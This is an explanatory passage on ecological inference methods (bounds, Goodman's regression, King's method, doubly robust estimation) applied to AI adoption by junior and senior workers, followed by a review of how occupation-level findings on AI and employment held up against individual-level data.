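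The range of possible junior adoption rates has a width equal to the smallest of A, 1 − A, x and 1 − x, divided by x, where A is the average adoption rate and x is the junior share of workers. When 30% of workers are junior, any average from 30% to 70% is compatible with a junior rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. Mid-range averages are the least informative because both groups have room to be far above or below them. Such averages are common, since 45% of all American workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues use AI for their job. The average limits the possible rate more tightly for a majority group. With 30% juniors and 45% adoption, the senior rate must be between 21% and 64%.

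The method needs an adoption rate, not an exposure score or a share of chats, because the identity is based on counts of people. The limits are also only as accurate as the averages. An adoption rate of 80% estimated from 20 survey respondents has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the true rate were 70%, the lower limit for juniors would fall from 33% to zero.

The outcome must also have a lowest and a highest possible value, but pay has no maximum. In the earlier example, where 60% of workers use AI and average pay is $48.80, users could average at most $76.50 if the minimum wage were $7.25. But they could average as little as $7.25 if non-users averaged $111.

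### Goodman's regression

Researchers compare occupations with different shares of juniors to get a single answer instead of a range. Here are invented figures for four occupations with 100 workers each.

| Occupation | Junior share | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 20% | 62% |
| Copywriters | 40% | 64% |
| Cooks | 60% | 22% |
| Cashiers | 80% | 26% |

Applying the bounds to each occupation and adding the results shows that between 10 and 108 of the 200 juniors use AI, or 5% to 54%. Merging the four occupations first would leave only a junior share of 50% and an overall adoption rate of 43.5%, which are consistent with any junior adoption rate from 0% to 87%. Merging discards information, so it is best to calculate bounds for the most detailed occupations with reliable data.

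Leo Goodman proposed a regression in 1953. If juniors had the same adoption rate in every occupation, and so did seniors, the identity would become the equation of a straight line:

A = S + (J − S)x

A researcher can fit this line to the four occupations and extend it in both directions. Its value at 0% juniors is the senior rate, here 81%, and its value at 100% juniors is the junior rate, here 6%.

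Taken literally, the assumption of constant rates is false. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out that if the rates were constant, two areas would determine both, and every other area would lie exactly on the line. In practice, the regression assumes only that the two rates do not vary systematically with the junior share, though they may vary between occupations.

These four occupations violate even that. Suppose that among auditors and copywriters, 70% of juniors and 60% of seniors use AI, and among cooks and cashiers, 30% of juniors and 10% of seniors do. Overall, 42% of juniors and 45% of seniors use it. Juniors are slightly behind only because most of them are cooks and cashiers, but the regression estimates their deficit at 75 points instead of 3. The regression line that put AI users $48 ahead of non-users in the wage example failed for the same reason.

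Sometimes the failure is obvious because the line gives an impossible rate. If the cashiers' adoption rate were 16% instead of 26%, the line would give juniors a rate of −4%. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, mentions older methods implying that −20% of African Americans voted. In a Wisconsin congressional district that Kuriwaki and McCartan examine, the regression implies that 102% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters also backed the Republican House candidate. Impossible answers can also arise by chance when the assumption is correct, because few groups consist entirely of one kind of person and the line has to extend well beyond the data. A possible answer can still be wrong. Rates of 6% and 81% lie within the bounds for the four occupations, yet both are off by about 36 percentage points.

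The neighbourhood model, which David Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, instead lets adoption differ between occupations but assumes that juniors and seniors in the same occupation adopt at the same rate. For the four occupations, it gives an adoption rate of 36% for juniors and 51% for seniors. The averages cannot show which model is better, because both estimate junior and senior rates within each occupation, which nobody recorded.

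### King's method and its critics

Gary King's method combines Goodman's regression with the bounds. In an occupation where 30% of workers are juniors, the rest are seniors, and 80% of all workers use AI, the share of juniors using it can range from 33%, if all seniors use it, to 100%, if 71% of seniors do. Every possible pair of junior and senior rates lies on a straight line between these two extremes.

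King assumes that the pairs of rates for all occupations come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. The method estimates the distribution's centre and spread from all the occupations together, then uses them to find the most likely points on each occupation's line. If the centre were 60% for juniors and 40% for seniors, the implied adoption rate in this occupation would be 46%, which is 34 points too low, so the method would raise both estimates. If junior and senior rates vary equally and independently across occupations, and we ignore the cut-off, the best estimates are 78% for juniors and 81% for seniors. If junior rates vary more, juniors get a larger share of the increase.

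This method never gives impossible rates, and it estimates the rates for each occupation as well as overall. But Kuriwaki and McCartan show that its basic version relies on the same condition as Goodman's regression, that neither rate varies systematically with the junior share. Although the cut-off makes better use of the data when that condition holds, it does not remove the bias that arises when the condition fails.

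King said the method "works in practice" but acknowledged that no method would be accurate every time. In a 1998 review, Freedman and colleagues replied that it worked when its assumptions held but could fail badly when they didn't, and that its diagnostic checks could not reliably show whether they held. In their test data, its estimates were similar to those from ordinary regression, and the neighbourhood model was more accurate. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King welcomed the critique but accused the reviewers of misrepresentation. Cho took a similar view to the critics in *If the Assumption Fits*, arguing that the basic assumptions are often inappropriate for aggregate data. Cho added that an extended version of the model can help but is difficult to apply properly.

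The critics are right in their main claim that the data only limit each occupation to a line of possible values, and that choosing a point on it requires an assumption about how occupations resemble one another.

### Comparing similar occupations

Kuriwaki and McCartan replace the implausible condition with a weaker one, coarsening at random. Among occupations with the same measured characteristics, the expected adoption rate of juniors must not depend on how many juniors there are or on the size of the occupation, and the same must hold for seniors. With Z for the measured characteristics and N for the number of workers, the condition for juniors is

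E[J | Z, x, N] = E[J | Z]

In the invented example, the only characteristic that matters is whether people work at a desk. A line through the auditors and copywriters gives 60% for seniors and 70% for juniors, and a line through the cooks and cashiers gives 10% for seniors and 30% for juniors. All four rates are correct. Of the 200 juniors, 60 work at desks and 140 don't, which gives the correct overall junior rate: (60 × 0.7 + 140 × 0.3) / 200 = 42%.

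A single regression can do the same work:

A = (a + bZ)x + (c + dZ)(1 − x)

Z is 1 for desk work and 0 otherwise. It appears twice, multiplied once by the junior share and once by the senior share, because desk work may affect the two groups differently. In this example, it raises adoption by 40 points among juniors and by 50 among seniors. A regression that included Z only once, as an ordinary control, would force the two effects to be equal. The straight-line relationship with x follows from the identity and coarsening at random, so it requires no further assumption. Researchers do have to decide how to model other characteristics, for example whether to assume that adoption rises steadily with education.

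The junior share must also vary enough among similar occupations. Suppose that 22% of copywriters were junior, instead of 40%, with everyone's behaviour unchanged. Their adoption rate would be 62.2%, and the line through the auditors and copywriters would still give the correct junior rate of 70%. But if a survey put the copywriters' rate one percentage point too high, the estimate for juniors would rise to 110%.

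More controls make coarsening at random more plausible but can leave too little variation in group shares for stable estimates. Kuriwaki and McCartan use George Wallace's 1968 campaign to illustrate this conflict. Controlling for the share of residents enslaved in 1860 would make the counties being compared more alike, but that share predicts the Black share a century later so well that the estimates would become highly unstable.

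### Two safeguards

In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2026), McCartan and Kuriwaki reduce the risk of modelling the controls wrongly. Their estimator for the junior rate has the form

Ĵ = (1/m) Σₒ [nₒf(Zₒ) + αₒ(Aₒ − Âₒ)]

- m is the number of occupations.
- nₒ is the number of juniors in occupation o, relative to the average occupation.
- f(Zₒ) is the junior rate that a flexible regression predicts for an occupation with those characteristics.
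- Aₒ − Âₒ is the regression's error in predicting the occupation's overall adoption rate.
- αₒ is a weight. With the correct weights, a weighted average of the adoption rates alone would give the junior rate.

The first term is the regression's estimate, and the second corrects it. The regression's errors average out under any weights if the regression is correct, and the second term removes them if the weights are correct. This estimator is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be correct. It does not protect against an omitted characteristic, since both parts depend on coarsening at random.

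McCartan and Kuriwaki compared methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 areas each. They generated the data with King's model but made the group shares and group rates depend on the same characteristics.

| Method | Controls | Typical error, in points | How often the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | 1.3 | 99% |
| Goodman | Yes | 1.4 | 86% |
| King | Yes | 1.6 | 74% |
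| King | No | 5.1 | 22% |
| Goodman | No | 5.4 | 31% |

Including the controls mattered far more than the choice among these methods. The main advantage of the doubly robust estimator in this test was a margin of error that better reflected the actual uncertainty.

The other safeguard is a sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a missing characteristic would have to be to overturn a result. The error from leaving it out is at most

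ρ × S* × C<sub>γ</sub> × C<sub>α</sub>

Researchers can estimate the scale factor S* from the data, and ρ is a correlation, so it is at most 1. C<sub>γ</sub> grows with how much of the remaining variation in adoption the missing characteristic would explain, and C<sub>α</sub> grows roughly with how much of the remaining variation in the junior share it would explain. Researchers cannot measure C<sub>γ</sub> and C<sub>α</sub>, but they can compare them with the values for characteristics they did record. If leaving out computer use would shift the estimated gap between juniors and seniors by 20 points, an equally important unrecorded characteristic could account for a gap of 10 points.

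### Assuming a direction

Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, ask researchers only for the direction of certain differences, not their size. Applied to AI use, there are two questions:

- Within an occupation, do juniors on average use AI more or less than seniors?
- Among workers of the same seniority, do those in occupations with more juniors use AI more or less?

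Goodman's regression gives the correct overall gap if the second difference is zero, and the neighbourhood model does if the first is zero. A researcher who knows the sign of either difference can tell whether the model that assumes it is zero overestimates or underestimates the gap. In the four occupations, the bounds alone put the junior rate anywhere from 77 points below the senior rate to 21 points above it. If the researcher knows that juniors generally have higher rates than seniors in the same occupation, the neighbourhood model's estimate of −15 becomes the lower limit. The range is then −15 to +21, which includes the true gap of −3.

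Sometimes researchers have reason to think that both differences go in the same direction, without knowing which. Elzayn and colleagues call this pattern contextual reinforcement. If they are right about the pattern, the true gap lies between the neighbourhood model's estimate and Goodman's, and the bounds may narrow that range further.

Elzayn and colleagues applied this idea to Covid-19 vaccination in 3,115 US counties. Under the method of bounds, the Republican vaccination rate could be anywhere from 77.4 percentage points below everyone else's to 52.8 above it. Assuming contextual reinforcement narrowed the range to between 5.5 and 47.9 points below. The assumption seems reasonable because sceptical residents can influence their neighbours and elect officials who don't require vaccination. The researchers also checked the assumed directions in linked health and voter records for about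 1.3 million people, who may not represent the country.

The same assumption, contextual reinforcement, wrongly implies a gap between −75 and −15 points when applied to all four occupations. It fails because juniors use AI more than seniors in the same occupation, but occupations with many juniors use it less. Applied only to the auditors and copywriters, it gives a range of 0.5 to 10 points, which includes the true gap of 10. Contextual reinforcement is therefore much safer among occupations with similar work.

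### Tests against known answers

Researchers can test these methods where individual records exist. Kuriwaki and McCartan used North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party registration of 5.1 million people. They applied each method to only the averages for 2,465 precincts. In reality, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. The estimate from King's method was 72 points, and every method they tested overestimated the gap. Controlling for education, age, income, population density and distance to a city or university reduced the error by only 6 points.

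The methods failed because Black voters in mostly Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts strongly influence the slope of the line. Party registration is only a proxy for voting, but we can use the file to calculate each method's error exactly.

Kuriwaki and McCartan also used anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts to test how well the methods estimate ticket-splitting, which here means voting for one party for president and the other for the House. The methods tended to underestimate it. In part of the Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters backed the Republican House candidate, but the regression estimate was 9%. Voters are least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone supports their party, and those precincts again had the most influence on the estimates.

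A test in the Miami area went much better. McCartan and Kuriwaki estimated the Republican share of registered voters by race in 1,759 precincts. Without controls, the estimates for white and Hispanic voters were each 9 points too high, and those for Black and Asian voters were negative. With a large set of controls, the errors fell to 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters, although the estimate for Asian voters remained very uncertain. One control was the share of Hispanic adults with Cuban origins, which the researchers included because they knew from local politics that this group is more Republican than other Hispanic voters.

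The method in the largest of these tests allows for the kind of failure seen in North Carolina. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, let each group's rate rise or fall in a straight line with the group's share of the population. The averages then determine three quantities, but the model has four unknowns, so they use the bounds to limit the fourth. They tried this on 459 datasets with known answers, on subjects such as literacy, mortality and voter registration. Their screening rules, which can be applied without knowing the answers, kept 181 datasets. For these, the new ranges were on average 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the true value in all but four cases. This is a good record, but it covers only the 39% of datasets that passed.

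### Do juniors in different occupations behave alike?

Kuriwaki and McCartan note that the groups in these methods don't have to be places, so they could be occupations. But these studies all apply the methods to subjects such as voting, vaccination and air pollution, not AI use at work. How well the methods would work with occupations is therefore a matter of judgement.

Without controls, the condition behind Goodman's and King's methods is not credible for AI use. It requires juniors in occupations with many juniors to use AI as much, on average, as juniors elsewhere. But many of those occupations are in kitchens and shops, where chatbots can help with fewer tasks. This is the North Carolina problem in reverse. If juniors use AI less where they are numerous, the regression will underestimate how likely juniors as a whole are to use it.

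Controls for the type of work would help, but even the best exposure score tested by Bick and colleagues leaves nearly half of the variation in occupations' adoption rates unexplained. The unexplained variation won't bias the comparison only if it is unrelated to the junior share, which is doubtful because employers' rules, pay and training requirements could all affect both who works in an occupation and who uses AI there. Controlling for pay and education as well would make the comparison fairer but leave less variation in the junior share. The US classification also has only 867 detailed occupations, about a third as many as there were precincts in North Carolina, and a survey may reach only a few people in each.

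Unlike in precinct data, AI adoption could itself change the makeup of the groups being studied. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, the junior share will fall most where adoption is highest. The regression estimates would then suggest that juniors rarely use AI, even if they use it as much as everyone else. Controlling for the junior share before ChatGPT would not solve this, because the remaining variation would come from changes in the share since then, which AI may have affected.

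Contextual reinforcement could hold among similar occupations if juniors use AI more and teach their older colleagues, but it could fail if occupations with many juniors give them closely supervised work and forbid AI. A small survey of individuals could help establish the direction, as the health records did for vaccination.

But if that survey asks about seniority, it also gives the junior rate for the whole workforce directly. Averages are then useful mainly for occupations with too few respondents, and even there a little individual data can help more than a better model. In the occupation with 30% juniors and 45% adoption, the averages are consistent with any junior rate from 0% to 100%. Asking 100 randomly chosen juniors whether they use AI would narrow that to a range about 20 points wide.

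## Which occupation-level findings held when researchers looked inside occupations?

Some of the best-known claims about automation and AI came from comparing occupations. Researchers have since tested several of these claims with data on individual workers, or on groups of workers within an occupation, and the results often changed.

### From 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. According to slides by Osborne, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then described occupations by nine O*NET characteristics that make automation harder, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. A statistical classifier used the labelled occupations to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They classed occupations above 70% as high-risk,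 along with everyone who worked in them.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used the tasks that workers reported in PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation risks varied with the tasks of American respondents, then used that relationship to calculate a separate risk for each worker. On average across 21 countries, 9% of jobs were at high risk, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The figure for the United States was also 9%.

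A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), helps to explain the fall from 47% to 9%. The researchers put 38% of US jobs at high risk when they ignored differences in tasks within occupations, and 9% when they allowed for those differences and changed nothing else. Those differences therefore account for 29 points of the 38-point fall, or about three quarters. The other nine points come from differences in data and modelling.

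Three quarters may be too much, because workers' answers are an imperfect guide to an occupation's risk. Predictions from weak evidence stay close to the average, so few pass a high threshold. Suppose half of all jobs have a risk of 90% and half a risk of 10%. If workers' answers explain only a quarter of the variance, the predicted risks will have a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 40. If the predictions follow a bell curve around 50%, only about 16% of jobs will have a predicted risk above 70%, although half of all jobs have a true risk above that level.

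Arntz and colleagues also disagreed with some of the occupational averages. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% risk of automation. In the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), Arntz and colleagues object that most of these clerks do tasks that would be hard to automate soon, such as dealing with people face to face. If clerks' individual risks averaged 98%, at least 93% of clerks would have to be above 70%. If most are below 70%, the average cannot be higher than 85%, and the original figure would be wrong for the occupation as a whole as well as for many of its members.

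OECD researchers later repeated the exercise for 32 countries. IZA World of Labor (2018) reports that they gave 14% of jobs a probability of automation above 70%, and another 32% a probability between 50% and 70%. Lowering the threshold to 50% would raise the share from 14% to 46%, close to Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States. Much of the public argument about 47% and 9% was about how many jobs exceed an arbitrary threshold.

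All of these estimates depend on the 70 hand labels, which the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* criticises. Arntz and colleagues corrected the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work, but they took their risk estimates from Frey and Osborne, so any mistake in the labels would carry over into their results.

Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) found that most of the change in American jobs between 2005 and 2015 came from changes in the work people did within each occupation, rather than from some occupations growing faster than others. This gives another reason to look inside occupations. How automated or repetitive an occupation was at the start of the period was only weakly related to its later employment growth. This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne's forecast, because the period ended before most of the technology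 that worried them was in wide use.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

With generative AI, one problem appeared larger when researchers looked inside occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

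Employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but occupation totals show little sign of it. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

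This doesn't show up in the totals because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. If a tenth of an occupation's workers are that young, and their number falls by 11% while the number of other workers grows by 6%, the occupation still grows by 4.3%.

The next table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It covers firms that were in the data from January 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

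| Age | Difference, in percentage points | With control for graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the estimates for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the second of those only at the 10% level. The fall came from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not become more likely to leave their jobs.

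Controlling for graduates halves the estimate, and it is unclear why. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may affect graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

Critics have proposed other explanations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* mainly objects that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that trends differed earlier. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. They attribute the first 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which leaves about 17. Relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019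 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years, so a return to normal is not enough to explain the full decline.

Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested that rising interest rates were responsible. Allowing for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates changes the estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8 points, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not capture the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office work. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires, and remote work didn't. They attribute the disagreement to Lambert and Schindler's use of online profiles and job adverts, though the two studies also define juniors differently.

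The fall may be this large only among ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error, and 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (21.3 and 23.1 points) and disagree most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference.

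The evidence from comparisons within firms has also weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare more and less exposed jobs in the same firm and month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. In August 2025, they reported that this comparison showed a fall of about 11% in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth. With newer data and better matching of job titles to occupations, the estimate is about 5% and no longer statistically significant under the same rules for choosing firms. Under looser rules that admit more firms, it is about 7% and significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has stayed at 10% to 12%.

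The finding that young workers did worse in exposed occupations holds, but how much worse they did is uncertain. The payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also include each worker's age but not whether the worker or the employer uses AI, a limit that more data of this kind would not remove.

### Seniority in the United States and Europe

In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues looked for the same pattern in online career profiles collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Their main samples contain 21.3 million records of jobs at large firms in the United States and 9.5 million in the European Union, from January 2021 to October 2025. They divided workers by seniority instead of age and compared occupations within the same firm and month.

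| Level | EU: all occupations | US: all occupations | EU: most exposed fifth against least | US: most exposed fifth against least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | −8.1% | −8.6% | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior | −6.4% | −7.2% | −4.0% | −5.3% |

The first two columns of figures show the change in employment since October 2022, and the last two show the part of that change associated with exposure after removing shocks to whole firms. The contraction is similar in the EU and the US, and most of it is not specific to exposed occupations. One step up, at associate level, employment grew by 17.2% in the EU and 10.3% in the US. Some of that growth could be due to promotions, which reduce employment at one level and increase it at the next.

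There is still more variety within single occupations. Among customer service representatives, entry-level and junior employment shrank in both the EU and the US, while associate-level employment grew in the EU and had no clear trend in the US. The occupation's exposure score cannot predict these differences because it is the same at every seniority level and in every country.

Exposure is also a weak predictor across occupations. In a random sample of 800 firms, the correlation between exposure and the change in an occupation's share of entry-level employment, weighted by occupation size, was −0.22 in the EU and −0.09 in the US. Even in the EU, exposure explains only about 5% of the variation.

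The choice of exposure score makes the pattern look neater than it might otherwise. Bagnoli and colleagues first tried three scores on a small sample of firms from the Dow Jones index. With the original scores from Eloundou and colleagues, junior employment fell by 5.4% in the least exposed fifth and 9.2% in the most exposed. With a score based on the tone of news coverage, it fell by 1.9% and 12.4%. They chose the news-based score for the main analysis partly because it put the five groups in the expected order. A score chosen because it matches falls in employment will appear to predict them well, at least in the firms used to choose it. The results from the larger samples therefore support the American payroll study, but they are not a fully independent test of it.

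### AI users in Danish records

The Danish evidence is more detailed because it shows which workers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

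Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation who neither used them nor had such encouragement. Those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so a comparison at a single point in time can't show that chatbots raised their pay.

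Humlum and Vestergaard compared the change in chatbot users' earnings since November 2022 with the change among non-users. The difference was close to zero, and their estimates exclude an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. They found no effect among people who used chatbots daily, or among those who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. They also found no statistically significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though those estimates are less precise.

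Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few changed to affect the average. People often change occupation for better pay, so this difference doesn't measure what AI is worth to them.

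The same data can be used to test whether AI explains the fall in early-career employment, which has also occurred in several exposed occupations in Denmark. If firms' use of AI were causing this fall, it should be larger at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference, and their estimates rule out an effect on the early-career share of employment larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so they could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of a total fall of about 0.6 points, or just under a quarter.

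Young people lost ground in exposed occupations in both the United States and Denmark. A 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrasted falling demand for novices in the United States with negligible effects in Denmark, but the Danish result comes from a different comparison, between AI adopters and non-adopters, so the two countries may be more alike than the review suggests.

### A regression with both levels

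A regression associated with the economist Yair Mundlak shows how the two comparisons are related. It includes a worker's own AI use and the average for the worker's occupation:

yᵢ = a + βuᵢ + γūₒ + eᵢ

- yᵢ is the outcome for worker i, such as hourly pay.
- uᵢ is 1 if the worker uses AI and 0 otherwise.
- ūₒ is the adoption rate in the worker's occupation.
- β is the average difference between a user and a non-user in the same occupation.
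- γ is the difference between two people with the same AI use of their own, if one works in an occupation with 100% adoption and the other in an occupation with almost none.
- a is a constant, and eᵢ covers everything else.

The pay rule for the three invented occupations in the discussion of the ecological fallacy has this form, with β = −$2 and γ = $50.

Averaging the equation over everyone in an occupation gives

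ȳₒ = a + (β + γ)ūₒ + ēₒ

A researcher who has only averages therefore estimates β + γ, or $48 in the example, and cannot separate the two. A researcher who has individual records but leaves out the occupation's adoption rate gets

β + η²γ

where η² is the share of the variation in AI use that lies between occupations. In the example, this is −2 + 0.25 × 50 = $10.50, the gap between all users and all non-users. Including both terms gives −$2, as does a regression with a separate constant for each occupation.

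The advantage of Mundlak's version is that it also estimates γ. Occupational averages are a reliable guide to individuals if γ is zero, because the slope across occupations is then the same as the difference between colleagues, but not if γ is large.

A large γ may come from sorting or from context. Using the change in pay since 2022 as the outcome removes fixed differences between occupations. γ then combines the effect of widespread AI use on everyone in the occupation with any other reason pay grew faster or slower in high-adoption occupations.

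Estimating the regression requires data on AI use and outcomes for the same people. Payroll records usually don't include AI use, and chat logs don't include pay. Giving each person their occupation's score doesn't help, because individual use uᵢ then equals the occupation average ūₒ.

The survey also needs enough respondents in each occupation. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, adoption rates vary across occupations with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With that much variation and ten respondents per occupation, the estimated rates would typically be off by about 14 points, and the estimate of γ would be about a third too small.

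None of the three employment studies estimates both coefficients. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people only within the same occupation and month, so their main results correspond to β, and anything that affects the whole occupation drops out. The two studies of age and seniority compare occupations with different exposure, so their estimates are closer to β + γ, though they use exposure instead of adoption. β can be zero even when β + γ is negative.

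### Effects that reach users and non-users alike

Data on individuals don't always give the better answer, because β doesn't capture an effect that reaches users and non-users equally.

Suppose two occupations of 100 workers each used to hire 12 people a year. AI use then reaches 10% in the first and 60% in the second, and hiring falls to 11 and 6. Employers in the second occupation need fewer recruits because AI has made their teams faster, and they don't care which team members use it. Users and non-users in that occupation have the same pay and job security, so β is zero. If the two occupations are alike in other respects, a comparison between them correctly shows that each extra 10 percentage points of adoption reduces hiring by one person a year.

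A survey of the second occupation's workers would miss the six people it would otherwise have hired. This limits the Danish results on individuals, because Humlum and Vestergaard sampled people who had jobs in the 11 occupations in 2024. Their comparison of workplaces covers hiring, but it could miss a fall in recruitment if firms that haven't adopted AI also stop recruiting because they expect to adopt it soon. Firms that adopt could also take business or staff from those that don't, which would make adoption look better for employment than it is overall.

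For the freelance translators who shared a fixed amount of spending, β is large and positive but β + γ is zero. Both figures are correct. A translator can use β to decide whether to use AI, while a translators' union needs β + γ.

Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept" and give three reasons to think it is small in Denmark. First, the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in the economy has stayed stable at about 20%. Second, in an economic model of the market, adopters affect non-adopters only when the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither has changed. Third, 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

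These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on the pay of people who have jobs, but they are less convincing about young people looking for work. The survey didn't include people who were never hired, and a stable total can hide a fall in a small group, as it did in the American payroll data. The model also leaves out firms that cut hiring before they adopt AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline.

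Comparing whole labour markets could help, because it captures much of the effect that spreads from one firm to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped US states by how much their workers use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. This fits an effect of adoption that comparisons between colleagues would miss. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the states with the most AI use also differ in their industries and in how they recovered from the pandemic.

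Occupation-level estimates can include effects on everyone in an occupation, but they also include the effects of anything else that happened to exposed occupations at the same time. The Danish data are stronger evidence about whether using AI has changed a worker's pay. Neither kind of study is decisive yet on whether AI has reduced hiring.

### Results by finding

The next table also includes some earlier findings that nobody seems to have tested with individual data on AI use.

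| Occupation-level finding | Evidence from inside occupations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation (Frey and Osborne) | 9% when each worker's own tasks count (Arntz and colleagues) | Shrank, partly because of modelling |
| Employment in the most exposed US occupations kept growing after 2022 | It fell by about 11% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Reversed for the young, held for older workers |
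| Young workers did worse in more exposed occupations | The gap remains within firms, at about 3% to 7% for the most exposed fifth (Brynjolfsson and colleagues; Bagnoli and colleagues) | Held in direction, shrank in size |
| Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations | It fell no more at workplaces that encourage chatbots (Humlum and Vestergaard) | The fall held, but adopting firms don't explain it |
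| Pay is higher in occupations with more AI use (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns) | Danish users earn 4% to 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation, but already did before ChatGPT (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Held as a correlation, with no sign of an effect on pay |
| Young workers' employment fell most where people hand tasks over to AI (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | No comparison of young workers who use AI in different ways | Untested |
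| Occupations lose fewer jobs when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks (Hampole and colleagues) | Estimates for occupations within firms, but not for individual workers | Untested among workers |
| Employment fell slightly in occupations with higher platform-based exposure (Yin and Ogut) | None, and reweighting to the workforce already shrinks most of the estimates | Untested |
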